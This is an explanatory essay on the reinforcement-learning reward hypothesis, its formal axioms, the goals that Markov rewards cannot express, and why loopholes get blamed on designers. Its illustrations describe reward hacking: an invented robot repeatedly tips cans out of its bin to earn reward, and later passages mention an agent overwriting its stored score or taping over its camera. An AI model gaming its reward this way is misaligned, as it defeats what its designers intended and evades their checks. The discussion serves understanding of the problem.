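# The reward hypothesis and the view that loopholes are the designer's error

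## What is the reward hypothesis?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal a person could have amounts to making the expected total of these numbers as large as possible. It is associated with the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, and university courses on reinforcement learning still teach it.

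Researchers have also long known that a program can score well by doing something nobody wanted. Many of them concluded that the fault lies with whoever wrote the reward, and that the learning algorithm worked correctly. This designer's-error view owes much of its appeal to the reward hypothesis. If a correct reward exists for every goal, a bad result suggests that somebody chose the wrong one. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the hypothesis covers, and stating that exactly requires some technical terms.

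### Agent, environment, policy and return

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide every problem into an *agent*, the learner that chooses actions, and an *environment*, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the environment is in a new state. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is only the component that makes the robot's high-level decisions. Its only information is whether the battery is high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go home to recharge. The battery, the gripper and the office are all part of the environment.

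The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Sutton and Barto count this rule as part of the environment, even when the hardware that computes it is inside the robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know how the rule works, because the boundary between agent and environment marks only what the agent can control. The *designer* is the person or team that sets up the task, including the reward.

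A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each available action. "When the battery is low, always recharge" is a piece of a policy. Learning consists in changing the policy in the light of experience, and the measure of success is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. In a task that never ends this sum can be infinite, so researchers usually count later rewards for less:

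G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it arrives at the next step, 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 one step after that. If the same reward r arrives at every step, the rewards after the first form the same endless series, delayed by one step. The sum is therefore G = r + γG, which gives G = r/(1 − γ).

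The discount rate, γ, is part of the statement of the goal, because changing it can change which behaviour is best. In an exercise in the textbook, an agent chooses between two loops, each two steps long. The quick loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, while the slow loop gives 0 and then 2. If the agent repeats its chosen loop forever, the return is 1/(1 − γ²) for the quick loop and 2γ/(1 − γ²) for the slow loop. An agent with γ = 0, which counts only the next reward, should therefore take the quick loop. At γ = 0.5 the two loops are equally good, and at γ = 0.9 the slow loop is better.

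Actions can have uncertain results, so policies are compared by their *expected* return, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. An *optimal policy* has an expected return at least as high as that of every other policy from every starting state. At least one optimal policy exists whenever the numbers of states, actions and possible rewards are finite.

### A robot that tips out its bin

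In an invented example, the can-collecting robot has a single choice to make. The designer wants a tidy office, so the reward function gives +1 each time the robot puts a can in its bin. The discount rate is 0.9. If the robot looks for litter, it bins one can every five steps on average. Its average reward is then 0.2 per step, and by the formula above its return is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

The robot can also get reward by tipping a can out of its own bin and putting it back, which takes two steps. This gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, so the return is 0.5/0.1 = 5 if we treat the reward as evenly spread. The optimal policy is to repeat this forever, which leaves the office as dirty as it was.

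The tidy office is the *intended objective*, what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward for each can is the *proxy reward*, which stands in for that objective. Tipping and refilling earns reward because the proxy has a *loophole*, a way to earn high reward without achieving the intended objective. A robot that does this has found an *exploit*.

Suppose the designer now subtracts 1 from the reward for each can tipped out. Each round of tipping and refilling then brings −1 followed by +1, so the return from cheating falls from 5 to about 0 (slightly below 0, strictly, because the −1 comes one step earlier). Honest collection still has a return of 2 and is now the better policy. The designer's-error view is most persuasive here, because the learning algorithm hasn't changed. A competent algorithm will find the cheat under the original reward and the honest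 policy under the amended one.

The example favors that view because its designer already knows about the tipping. Even the amended version would reward the robot for taking a full can off somebody's desk. The first edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, from 1998, ruled this out by rewarding the robot only for cans confirmed as empty. The 2018 edition rewards it for each can collected, without that condition.

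### The wording and where it came from

The reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes this wording from Sutton.

A scalar is a single number, so a designer who cares about both cans and flat batteries has to set how much one counts against the other, as the figure of −3 does. Because the quantity is a cumulative sum, a loss now can be worth taking for a larger gain later. Because it is an expected value, two policies with the same average are equally good, however widely the results of one vary. The word "received" doesn't specify who supplies the number. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between cases where the agent can work out the reward from its own observations and cases where an outside observer provides it. The second case is normal when a designer wants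 something done.

The vaguest words in the hypothesis are "well thought of", and teaching materials tend to omit them. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, for example, state that all goals "can be described by" the maximization of expected cumulative reward. This is a stronger claim, because thinking of a goal in terms of reward can be useful for building a learning system even if the reward doesn't describe the goal completely.

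Bowling and colleagues trace the wording of the hypothesis to a 2004 web page of Sutton's, to Littman in 2017 and to Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, an account of a public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, also says that Sutton postulated it in 2004. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), including Littman, call it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. But in the textbook's end-of-chapter notes, Sutton and Barto write that Littman suggested the hypothesis in a personal communication. Most likely, the idea was Littman's or grew out of an exchange between him and Sutton, and Sutton first put it on the web.

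The 1998 edition of the textbook does not state the reward hypothesis, though the corresponding passage is otherwise much the same. It already presents the use of a reward signal to formalize a goal as one of the most distinctive features of reinforcement learning, and says that this might look limiting but has worked well in practice. It also has the same examples, including a robot that learns to walk and earns reward in proportion to its forward motion. The later edition added the sentence about *all* goals and purposes, which turned a modelling choice into a claim about goals in general. The textbook still supports it with a list of cases in which the method worked, which is decent evidence that the method is useful but rather thin evidence for a claim about everything people mean by a purpose.

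*Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022), a set of student notes, summarizes a guest lecture on the hypothesis that Littman gave for an online course. Littman began with the proverb about fishing, comparing giving a man a fish to ordinary programming and teaching him to fish to supervised learning, in which a program learns from worked examples. Littman then added a third option, which is to give the man a need for fish and let him work out the rest. According to Littman, anyone who accepts the hypothesis has two jobs left, deciding what rewards agents should maximize and designing algorithms that maximize them. The designer's-error view rests on the same division of labour. Littman also cautioned that a cumulative sum of rewards may not capture an aversion to risk or a wish for varied behaviour, and that people do not generally admire the single-minded pursuit of one goal in one another.

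The hypothesis is still taught. Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote it in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture given at Edinburgh, with the dates 2004 and 2017. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the modern field.

### What it takes from expected utility theory

The idea that one number can stand for everything a person wants is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The reward hypothesis keeps the single number and the expected value, but it also requires the number to be a sum of rewards that arrive step by step. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's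 theorem, a utility belongs to an outcome as a whole, such as the entire history of what a robot did and saw.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with a person's preferences and derive a number from them, whereas reinforcement learning starts with the number. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that the theory in its usual form takes the reward signal as given and so "sidesteps the entire subject of utility theory". Barto considers this an advantage on the whole, because it let researchers develop general algorithms without assuming anything about how rewards arise in a particular case. That seems right as an explanation of the field's progress. But it also means that the mathematics of learning does not address whether a given reward matches anybody's preferences, so somebody has to answer that question by other means.

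### "Reward is enough" is a different claim

People easily confuse the reward hypothesis with a second hypothesis from 2021, partly because Sutton contributed to both. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimizes its hunger still has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember the place and mislead its rivals. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need sight, dexterity, memory and even the social skill to get small children to make less mess. On this view, nobody has to set a separate objective for each ability, because in a rich enough environment the abilities all arise from maximizing the one reward.

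Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the reward hypothesis with their own. The reward hypothesis concerns whether rewards can represent every goal, while theirs concerns which abilities arise from pursuing any one such goal. The two are still related. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and Sutton repeated the definition in an interview published by AIhub. Bowling and colleagues point out that if this definition is right and rewards can represent every goal, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. This helps explain why a remark about goals attracted so much attention.

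The two hypotheses have different implications for loopholes, though. Silver and colleagues suggest that the path to general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. A squirrel that maximized its survival time or minimized its pain would also need to see, move and handle things. This should give designers little comfort, because it implies that an agent with a badly chosen reward can become just as able as one with a good reward. For example, the robot that tips out its bin also needs good eyesight and a steady gripper.

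### Existence, specification and pursuit

Discussions of reward often conflate three claims: that a suitable reward exists for a given goal, that a person can write it down, and that an agent trained on it will pursue it. The reward hypothesis is only the first claim. The view that loopholes are the designer's error also needs the second, because it makes little sense to blame designers for not writing down a reward that no one could have written.

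The reward hypothesis is a claim about existence, which is clearest in its formal version. Bowling and colleagues take it to mean that for any set of preferences over possible histories, there is some reward function, together with some way of discounting, that ranks policies exactly as those preferences do. Not all preferences meet this condition, and finding out which ones do requires proof. Even when a suitable reward function exists, the theorem need not tell the designer what it is. Similarly, an optimal way to play chess exists, but, as Sutton and Barto note, large purpose-built computers still cannot compute the optimal moves.

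Writing down a reward is harder than the examples make it look, and the textbook's advice on choosing rewards presupposes that it can go wrong. The −3 for a rescue, for example, amounts to a judgement that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good, and nothing in the theory establishes that three is the right number. The penalty also has to offset a benefit, because in the textbook's version the rescued robot comes back with a full battery. If the penalty were 0, running flat would recharge the robot without penalty, and a robot with a low battery would always do at least as well by continuing to search as by going home.

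Designers sometimes leave something out of the reward because they thought it too obvious to mention. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot in a maze that earns +1 for getting out and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a while the designer notices that the robot is not getting any faster. It has no incentive to, because every route out of the maze has a return of exactly 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The designer could make faster escapes earn a higher return by giving a reward of −1 per step, or by using a discount rate of 0.9, which makes the return about 0.39 for an escape on the tenth step and about 0.14 for one on the twentieth.

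Other goals are hard to quantify. Littman's example, in Bochman's notes, is the air conditioning in a car. It is easy to measure how much fuel it uses but hard to measure the passengers' comfort, and they may well disagree about it. In such cases, the designer can let people supply the reward as they go along. Silver and colleagues mention explicit approval, thumbs-up buttons, questionnaires and remarks in ordinary language as ways to capture "I'll know it when I see it" goals. The designer then doesn't have to find a formula, but the reward is still a proxy, because the agent maximizes people's expressed approval, which may not match the result they wanted.

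An agent can pursue a goal badly even when the reward states it correctly. Sutton and Barto say that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Real agents therefore approximate, and they put most of their effort into the situations they meet most often. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, plays with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto acknowledge that it may make bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, those that never come up against expert opponents. Winning at backgammon is a very clear goal, so if TD-Gammon blunders in one of those positions, the mistake is in what it learned, and a better reward function is not the obvious remedy.

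## Can every goal be written as a single reward number?

Not every goal can be written as a single reward number. A goal can be expressed as a reward that depends only on the latest step exactly when it meets five conditions, and some ordinary goals fail one of them. Bowling and colleagues proved this while trying to state what the reward hypothesis assumes, not to defend or refute it. Their result depends on how they define a goal.

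### Goals as rankings of histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of *histories*, the full records of what an agent observed and did. A short history of the can-collecting robot might be "battery high, search; battery low, search; battery low, recharge". Because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. The ranking does not refer to any environment, so a person can rank histories that will never occur. The environment only limits which gambles an agent can bring about.

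Each policy produces a gamble over histories after n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onwards, its gamble always ranks at least as high, so a slow start doesn't count against a policy. If the ranking never stops reversing, the policies are unranked. A reward expresses the goal if the expected sum of rewards puts the policies in the same order. The discount rate may differ from step to step, so the definition covers tasks that end, tasks with ordinary discounting, and tasks where only the long-run average matters.

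Requiring a reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, as well as put the right one on top, is a strict standard. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why it would be of little use to require only that the right policy come out on top. Any policy that picks one definite action in each state can be made optimal, for instance by a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for departing from it. But a designer can write that reward only after working out what the agent should do in every state, which the agent was supposed to learn. Agents also rarely learn an optimal policy, so their behavior depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

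### A reward with a memory

Four of the five conditions are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Completeness* means that, for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, must rank A at least as high as C. *Independence* means that mixing two gambles with the same third one, with the same probability, doesn't change which is preferred. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. *Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

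Given these four, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility u for every history, and a reward follows at once. Let the reward for each step be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate utilities and leaves the utility of the finished history minus the utility of the empty history, which is a constant. So for any goal that satisfies the four axioms, maximizing the expected total reward amounts to pursuing the goal.

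This reward depends on everything that has happened, whereas standard learning algorithms assume a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. Suppose a designer wants the robot to inspect each room once a day. Its first visit to the kitchen each day raises the utility and its second adds nothing, so the same step earns different rewards, and calculating them requires a record of earlier visits. In general, that record would have to cover the whole past, which may be more than a limited agent or observer can manage.

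### The axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It ensures that adding the same step to the front of two histories only scales the difference between them by a fixed factor, the discount rate for that step. Preferences contain no quantities to scale, so the axiom uses gambles instead. In terms of utilities, "A beats B by as much as C beats D" means u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), which rearranges to u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Someone with these utilities is indifferent between a fair coin flip that yields A or D and one that yields B or C. Indifference between gambles on an uneven coin can likewise express that one difference is γ times another.

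Under the axiom, the following two gambles must be equally good for every step t, with its discount rate γ, and for every A and B:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ);
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ).

Let t be an hour in which the robot only waits. If γ is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses between A and B, and they differ only in which outcome is delayed by the wait. The person must be indifferent between the gambles, even if A is far better than B. If γ is 0.9, the delayed outcome has a probability of about 0.526 and the other about 0.474. Suppose A has a utility of 10, B has a utility of 0, and waiting earns no reward. A delayed A is then worth 9, and both gambles have a utility of about 4.74.

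The theorem now takes only a few lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone, and let B be the empty history. Equating the utilities of the two gambles gives

u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

Applying the same equation to A, and to whatever follows, turns the utility of a history into the discounted sum r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, where each reward depends on one step. The algebra also works in reverse, so a Markov reward that expresses a goal exists if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

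Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to a notation whose meaning is an ordering of policies. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank the policies in the same order. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change the order, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

If discount rates may exceed 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to a simpler condition that adding the same first step to two futures never changes which of them is better. In other words, the past must not affect which future is preferable. The goal of having every room inspected once violates this condition, because whether the kitchen or the hall is the better room to visit next depends on which one has already been visited.

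### When the goal belongs to a designer

So far the agent has held the goal, but a designer can hold it instead and may see things that the agent does not. The can-collecting robot perceives only its battery level, whereas its designer might have a camera on the office floor. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by applying the same axioms to the designer's record of observations. If the designer's preferences between such records satisfy all five axioms, a reward can express the goal using only the designer's latest observation. The designer computes this reward, discounts it and sends it to the agent.

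Whether a reward is Markov thus depends on whose observations make up the latest step. A reward for a clear floor is Markov for the designer with the camera, but the robot can't tell why its reward went up. The theorem guarantees that this reward ranks the policies correctly, but the robot may still be unable to learn a good one, because it can't see what is on the floor and so can hardly respond to it.

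### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who receives only rewards. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, which must all rank above the rest. It might be a partial ordering of policies, in which Alice marks some as excellent and some as terrible and does not care about the others. Or it might be a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For each kind of task, they found an example that no Markov reward can express.

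In one of their counterexamples, there are two states, and taking action a₂ in the first keeps the agent there forever. Alice accepts only the policy that takes a₂ in the first state and would take a₁ in the second. No reward can make this policy better than one that takes a₂ in both states, because the agent never reaches the second state, so both policies earn the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type and exclude it because their definition requires policies that lead to identical histories to be equally good. That is reasonable if a goal concerns only what happens, but a designer who is unsure whether the agent will stay out of the second state might still care what it would do there.

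The other counterexample, the entailment type, is harder to dismiss. Alice will accept a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second, or the reverse, but not the same action in both. Suppose either action in the first state leads to the second, where the task ends after one more action. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the second.

| Policy | Alice's view | Return |
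|---|---|---|
| a₁ then a₂ | acceptable | x₁ + γy₂ |
| a₂ then a₁ | acceptable | x₂ + γy₁ |
| a₁ then a₁ | unacceptable | x₁ + γy₁ |
| a₂ then a₂ | unacceptable | x₂ + γy₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with return V, the unacceptable policies' returns must add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V, which makes the unacceptable policies optimal too. A Markov reward cannot make the value of the second action depend on the first, so if both actions are optimal in each state, every combination of them is optimal.

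An ordinary instruction can have the same problem. On a grid, "always move in the same direction" makes four policies acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks these four above all others if the state is only the agent's position. Including the previous move in the state fixes this. The same change to the two-state example would let Alice give a reward of 1 when the second action differs from the first.

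Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that there is none. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each reward multiplied by how often the policy earns it on average, with later occasions counting for less. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, the task is inexpressible. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, because if those are all worse, so are the other unacceptable policies.

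The method is fast relative to the size of its input, but the input is large. Alice has to supply a complete model of the environment and a list of the policies she accepts. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million policies to choose from. The speed also depends on letting the rewards take any value. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

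To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. Some of the sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and more were when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, so the counterexamples are evidently not rare exceptions. But a random set of policies is not much like a goal a person would have, so the experiment doesn't show how often designers run into the problem.

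### Several objectives

Most designers want more than one thing. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), replies that a weighted sum can represent only some of the trade-offs people want to make.

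Suppose one driving style scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If punctuality has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the better of the two extreme styles always scores at least 5, while the moderate style always scores 4, so no weighted sum will select the moderate style. Choosing between the extremes by tossing a coin would give an average of 5 on both counts, but it would not satisfy a passenger who wants a tolerable ride every time.

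Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as an objective that combines several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, this means that no single Markov reward can express the goal of maximizing the lowest score, maximizing the number of scores that reach a threshold, or maximizing the scores in strict order of priority. For example, an agent that has to keep the lower of two running totals as high as possible should work on whichever is behind, so it needs to know what it has already earned.

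Having several objectives does not by itself refute the hypothesis, however. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an organism could not combine pain and hunger in one signal, since pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also criticize the hypothesis but concede that the state can include weights that change with the circumstances. That seems to answer the objection about pain and hunger.

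### Limits that must hold on average

Goals with a limit attached, which researchers call constrained problems, pose a stronger challenge. Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot wants it to collect as many cans as possible while needing no more than one rescue a day on average. The robot has three plans for the day.

| Plan | Cans | Rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 1 |
| Reckless | 30 | 2 |
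| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The designer prefers the cautious plan because the reckless plan breaks the limit. Suppose the robot instead tosses a coin each morning and stays idle on tails. Following the reckless plan on heads then averages 15 cans and one rescue, which the limit allows, while following the cautious plan on heads averages 5 cans and half a rescue. The designer now prefers the reckless plan on heads, although the only change was to mix both plans with the same idle day. This violates independence, so no reward can express the goal, even one that depends on the entire history.

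The best the designer can do within the limit is a coin toss between the reckless and idle plans. No reward makes the coin toss better than both plans, because a mixture of two plans always scores between them. With a penalty of 15 points per rescue, for example, the reckless plan, the idle plan and the coin toss all score 0, and the cautious plan scores −5. The coin toss is then optimal, but so are the reckless and idle plans. With a slightly smaller penalty, only the reckless plan is optimal, and with a slightly larger one, only the idle plan is.

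Bowling and colleagues respond that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. This has some merit, since a designer who prefers recklessness on heads before the toss, but caution once the coin has landed on heads, looks inconsistent. But the designer can answer that the limit applies to the average over many days, so no single day should be judged on its own. Budgets and staffing often work like this, and it would be odd to say that a manager with a budget has no goal.

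Hamidi and Deacon think that biological drives have the same structure, because temperature or acidity must stay within lethal limits, and an animal may have to gather food within a "survival budget". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lethal limit applies to each life separately, and a safe average doesn't help an animal that dies on one bad day. A preference for histories in which the animal survives can satisfy independence.

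### Safety before everything else

Constrained problems can violate continuity as well. Some goals violate only continuity, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what they require. Its main example is "Safety First", a preference that ranks any chance of a catastrophe, however small, below any safe option. No mixture of a good outcome and the catastrophe can then be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, so continuity fails.

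A large penalty cannot reproduce this preference. Suppose a catastrophe carries a penalty of a million points, and a risky option otherwise brings 10 points more than a safe one. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the risk whenever the probability of catastrophe is below about 1 in 100,000. A bigger penalty lowers this threshold but does not remove it. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, Shakerinava and colleagues show that the preference needs two numbers in strict order of priority. The agent first compares probabilities of safety, and uses expected reward only to break ties. Learning problems of this kind keep some convenient properties of ordinary ones, including an optimal policy that never needs to choose actions at random.

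They acknowledge two limits to this result. First, a single reward may still be good enough for the task when the designer knows the environment and it never changes. If the available policies differ in risk by at least some minimum amount, a sufficiently large penalty will always favour the safer one. Second, strict priorities are appropriate only where the designer refuses to trade one objective for another, which may be uncommon. A robot that strictly followed Safety First would give up all its useful work to slightly reduce a one-in-a-billion risk, and few designers would want that.

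### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually describe this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward cannot express such a utility. When the discount rate is at least 0.5, any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so the designer can't keep the ranking while giving less weight to each additional point. This rules out all the standard formulas for risk aversion. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent already has, but a Markov reward does not depend on that amount.

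Such preferences satisfy the first four axioms and fail only the one about time. They can still be written as a reward if the state includes the total so far, because the reward for each step can then be the resulting rise in utility.

A penalty on variance can be hard to write as a single reward. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its mean total minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Taking the opposite of what chance gave always makes the total 1, for a higher score of 1. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the axiom about time and suggest adding the first reward to the state.

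That works for this example, but the scoring rule also violates independence. It ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0. Mixing each equally with 0 reverses the ranking, because an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while a certain 0 still scores 0. The rule therefore ranks getting nothing above a chance of getting something with no risk of loss. Here the problem seems to be the preference, not the reward hypothesis.

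### Keeping options open

Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent never has to go back, but it must not enter a state it can't return from. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this task, for example by penalizing every such state. But no single reward expresses it in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what the agent could do. To write the reward, the designer would have to list the dead ends in advance, and the point of reinforcement learning is largely that nobody has to know the environment that well.

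This difficulty arises because two environments can produce the same history even if only one of them offers a way back. A ranking of histories cannot distinguish the two, so the task is not a goal as Bowling and colleagues define it, whether or not the reward is a single number. The task is still sensible to want, particularly when an agent trains in a simulation and then works in a real building. Abel and colleagues found a similar problem without using modal language. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no one reward that suits them all, so the designer has to know which environment the agent will end up in.

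### Values with no common measure

Philosophers have found completeness the hardest axiom to accept. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues discuss the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Chang remarks that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, but only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Anyone who writes down a reward has to treat every pair of experiences as comparable.

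Declaring two options equal expresses indifference, which is different from being unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should prefer one of them after a small rise in its salary, but people who find two careers impossible to compare often remain just as undecided after the rise. A reward function cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

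Hamidi and Deacon find the same incomparability in evolution, where grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches and neither is better. This example doesn't bear directly on the hypothesis, because nobody in it holds a preference that a reward would have to express, and Hamidi and Deacon say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms. Abel and colleagues don't reject it either, but they ask researchers to notice what a scalar reward excludes and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. Abel and Ho have since compared about a dozen of these, including average rewards, constraints and temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always". Many can express goals that Markov rewards cannot, but Markov rewards are popular partly because they make planning and learning easy to compute.

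### When a goal fails an axiom

A designer's options for such a goal depend on which axiom it violates. If it violates only temporal γ-indifference, a reward based on the whole history still exists, and the designer can make it Markov by adding the relevant part of the past to the state, such as the previous move, the rooms already visited or the total so far. The larger state makes learning slower, and the designer has to identify which part of the past is relevant. If the goal violates completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity, adding history to the state doesn't help. Even a reward based on the whole history expresses preferences as an expected utility, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only preferences that satisfy all four of these axioms can be expressed that way.

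The other response is to deny that such a preference is a proper goal. In discussing human irrationality, Bowling and colleagues distinguish how people behave from the goals they express, and say their theorem assumes goals that people can express rationally. This is convincing for circular preferences, but less so for a limit on average rescues or a refusal to rank justice against happiness. If those do not count as goals, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" means only goals that satisfy five axioms, and the hypothesis's defenders have made it true by definition.

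If a designer's goal fails an axiom, no Markov reward on the given state can express it correctly. Some reward may still make the desired policy optimal in a fixed and familiar environment, but it will get other comparisons wrong, and changing the penalty from 15 to 16 cannot fix that. Skalse and Abate conclude that careful reward specification is sometimes not enough, and they cite specialized learning algorithms for several of the goals that a Markov reward cannot express. A designer who ignored these options may have chosen the wrong state or the wrong kind of algorithm, but did not overlook a better reward.

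The designer of the robot that tips out its own bin could have written a correct reward but wrote a different one. Wanting a tidy office violates none of the axioms, and with a camera watching the floor, the designer could have rewarded the robot for every time step on which the floor was clear.

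## Why did reinforcement learning put loopholes down to the designer?

In reinforcement learning, an agent succeeds if it earns a high return. A robot that earns one by tipping out its own bin has therefore succeeded, and if people dislike the result, the mistake seems to be in the task its designer gave it. This conclusion follows from how the field defines a task, so researchers didn't need a theory of blame to reach it.

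### Why the reward lies outside the agent

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore count as environment, because the agent can send a motor a command but cannot simply decide where the arm ends up. The boundary can move from task to task. In a complicated robot, one agent may make high-level decisions that a lower-level agent receives as part of its state. Designers set the boundary when they choose the states, actions and rewards.

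For rewards, Sutton and Barto draw the boundary by ruling out changes by the agent, because the reward defines the task, rather than by checking whether the agent can make them. This is a requirement for a well-posed task, much like the rule that students may not mark their own exams.

The slides that go with the textbook, which a course at Bryn Mawr College used in 2011, shorten the textbook's requirement into a factual claim. In the slides, Sutton and Barto put the reward computation in the environment "because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily". That may be false of a particular machine. If the can-collecting robot keeps its score in memory that it can overwrite, the designer has broken the textbook's requirement. A designer who learned the rule from the slides might never think to check for this.

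The rule also permits more than it seems to. A robot that covers its camera with tape changes its reward by acting on the world, just as it does when it picks up a can. Neither action changes the reward *arbitrarily*, so the rule allows both.

The mathematics has no separate term for what the designer meant. In the textbook's notation, p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent takes action a in state s. A single function covers both where the cans go and how many points they bring. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let U(π) be how well π serves the intended objective. In the theory, an algorithm's shortfall is the gap between R(π) and the highest return any policy could achieve. This gap is zero for a robot that has perfected the trick with the bin. The robot falls far short in U, but U does not appear in the formal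 problem, so a proof that the algorithm finds an optimal policy holds for this robot too.

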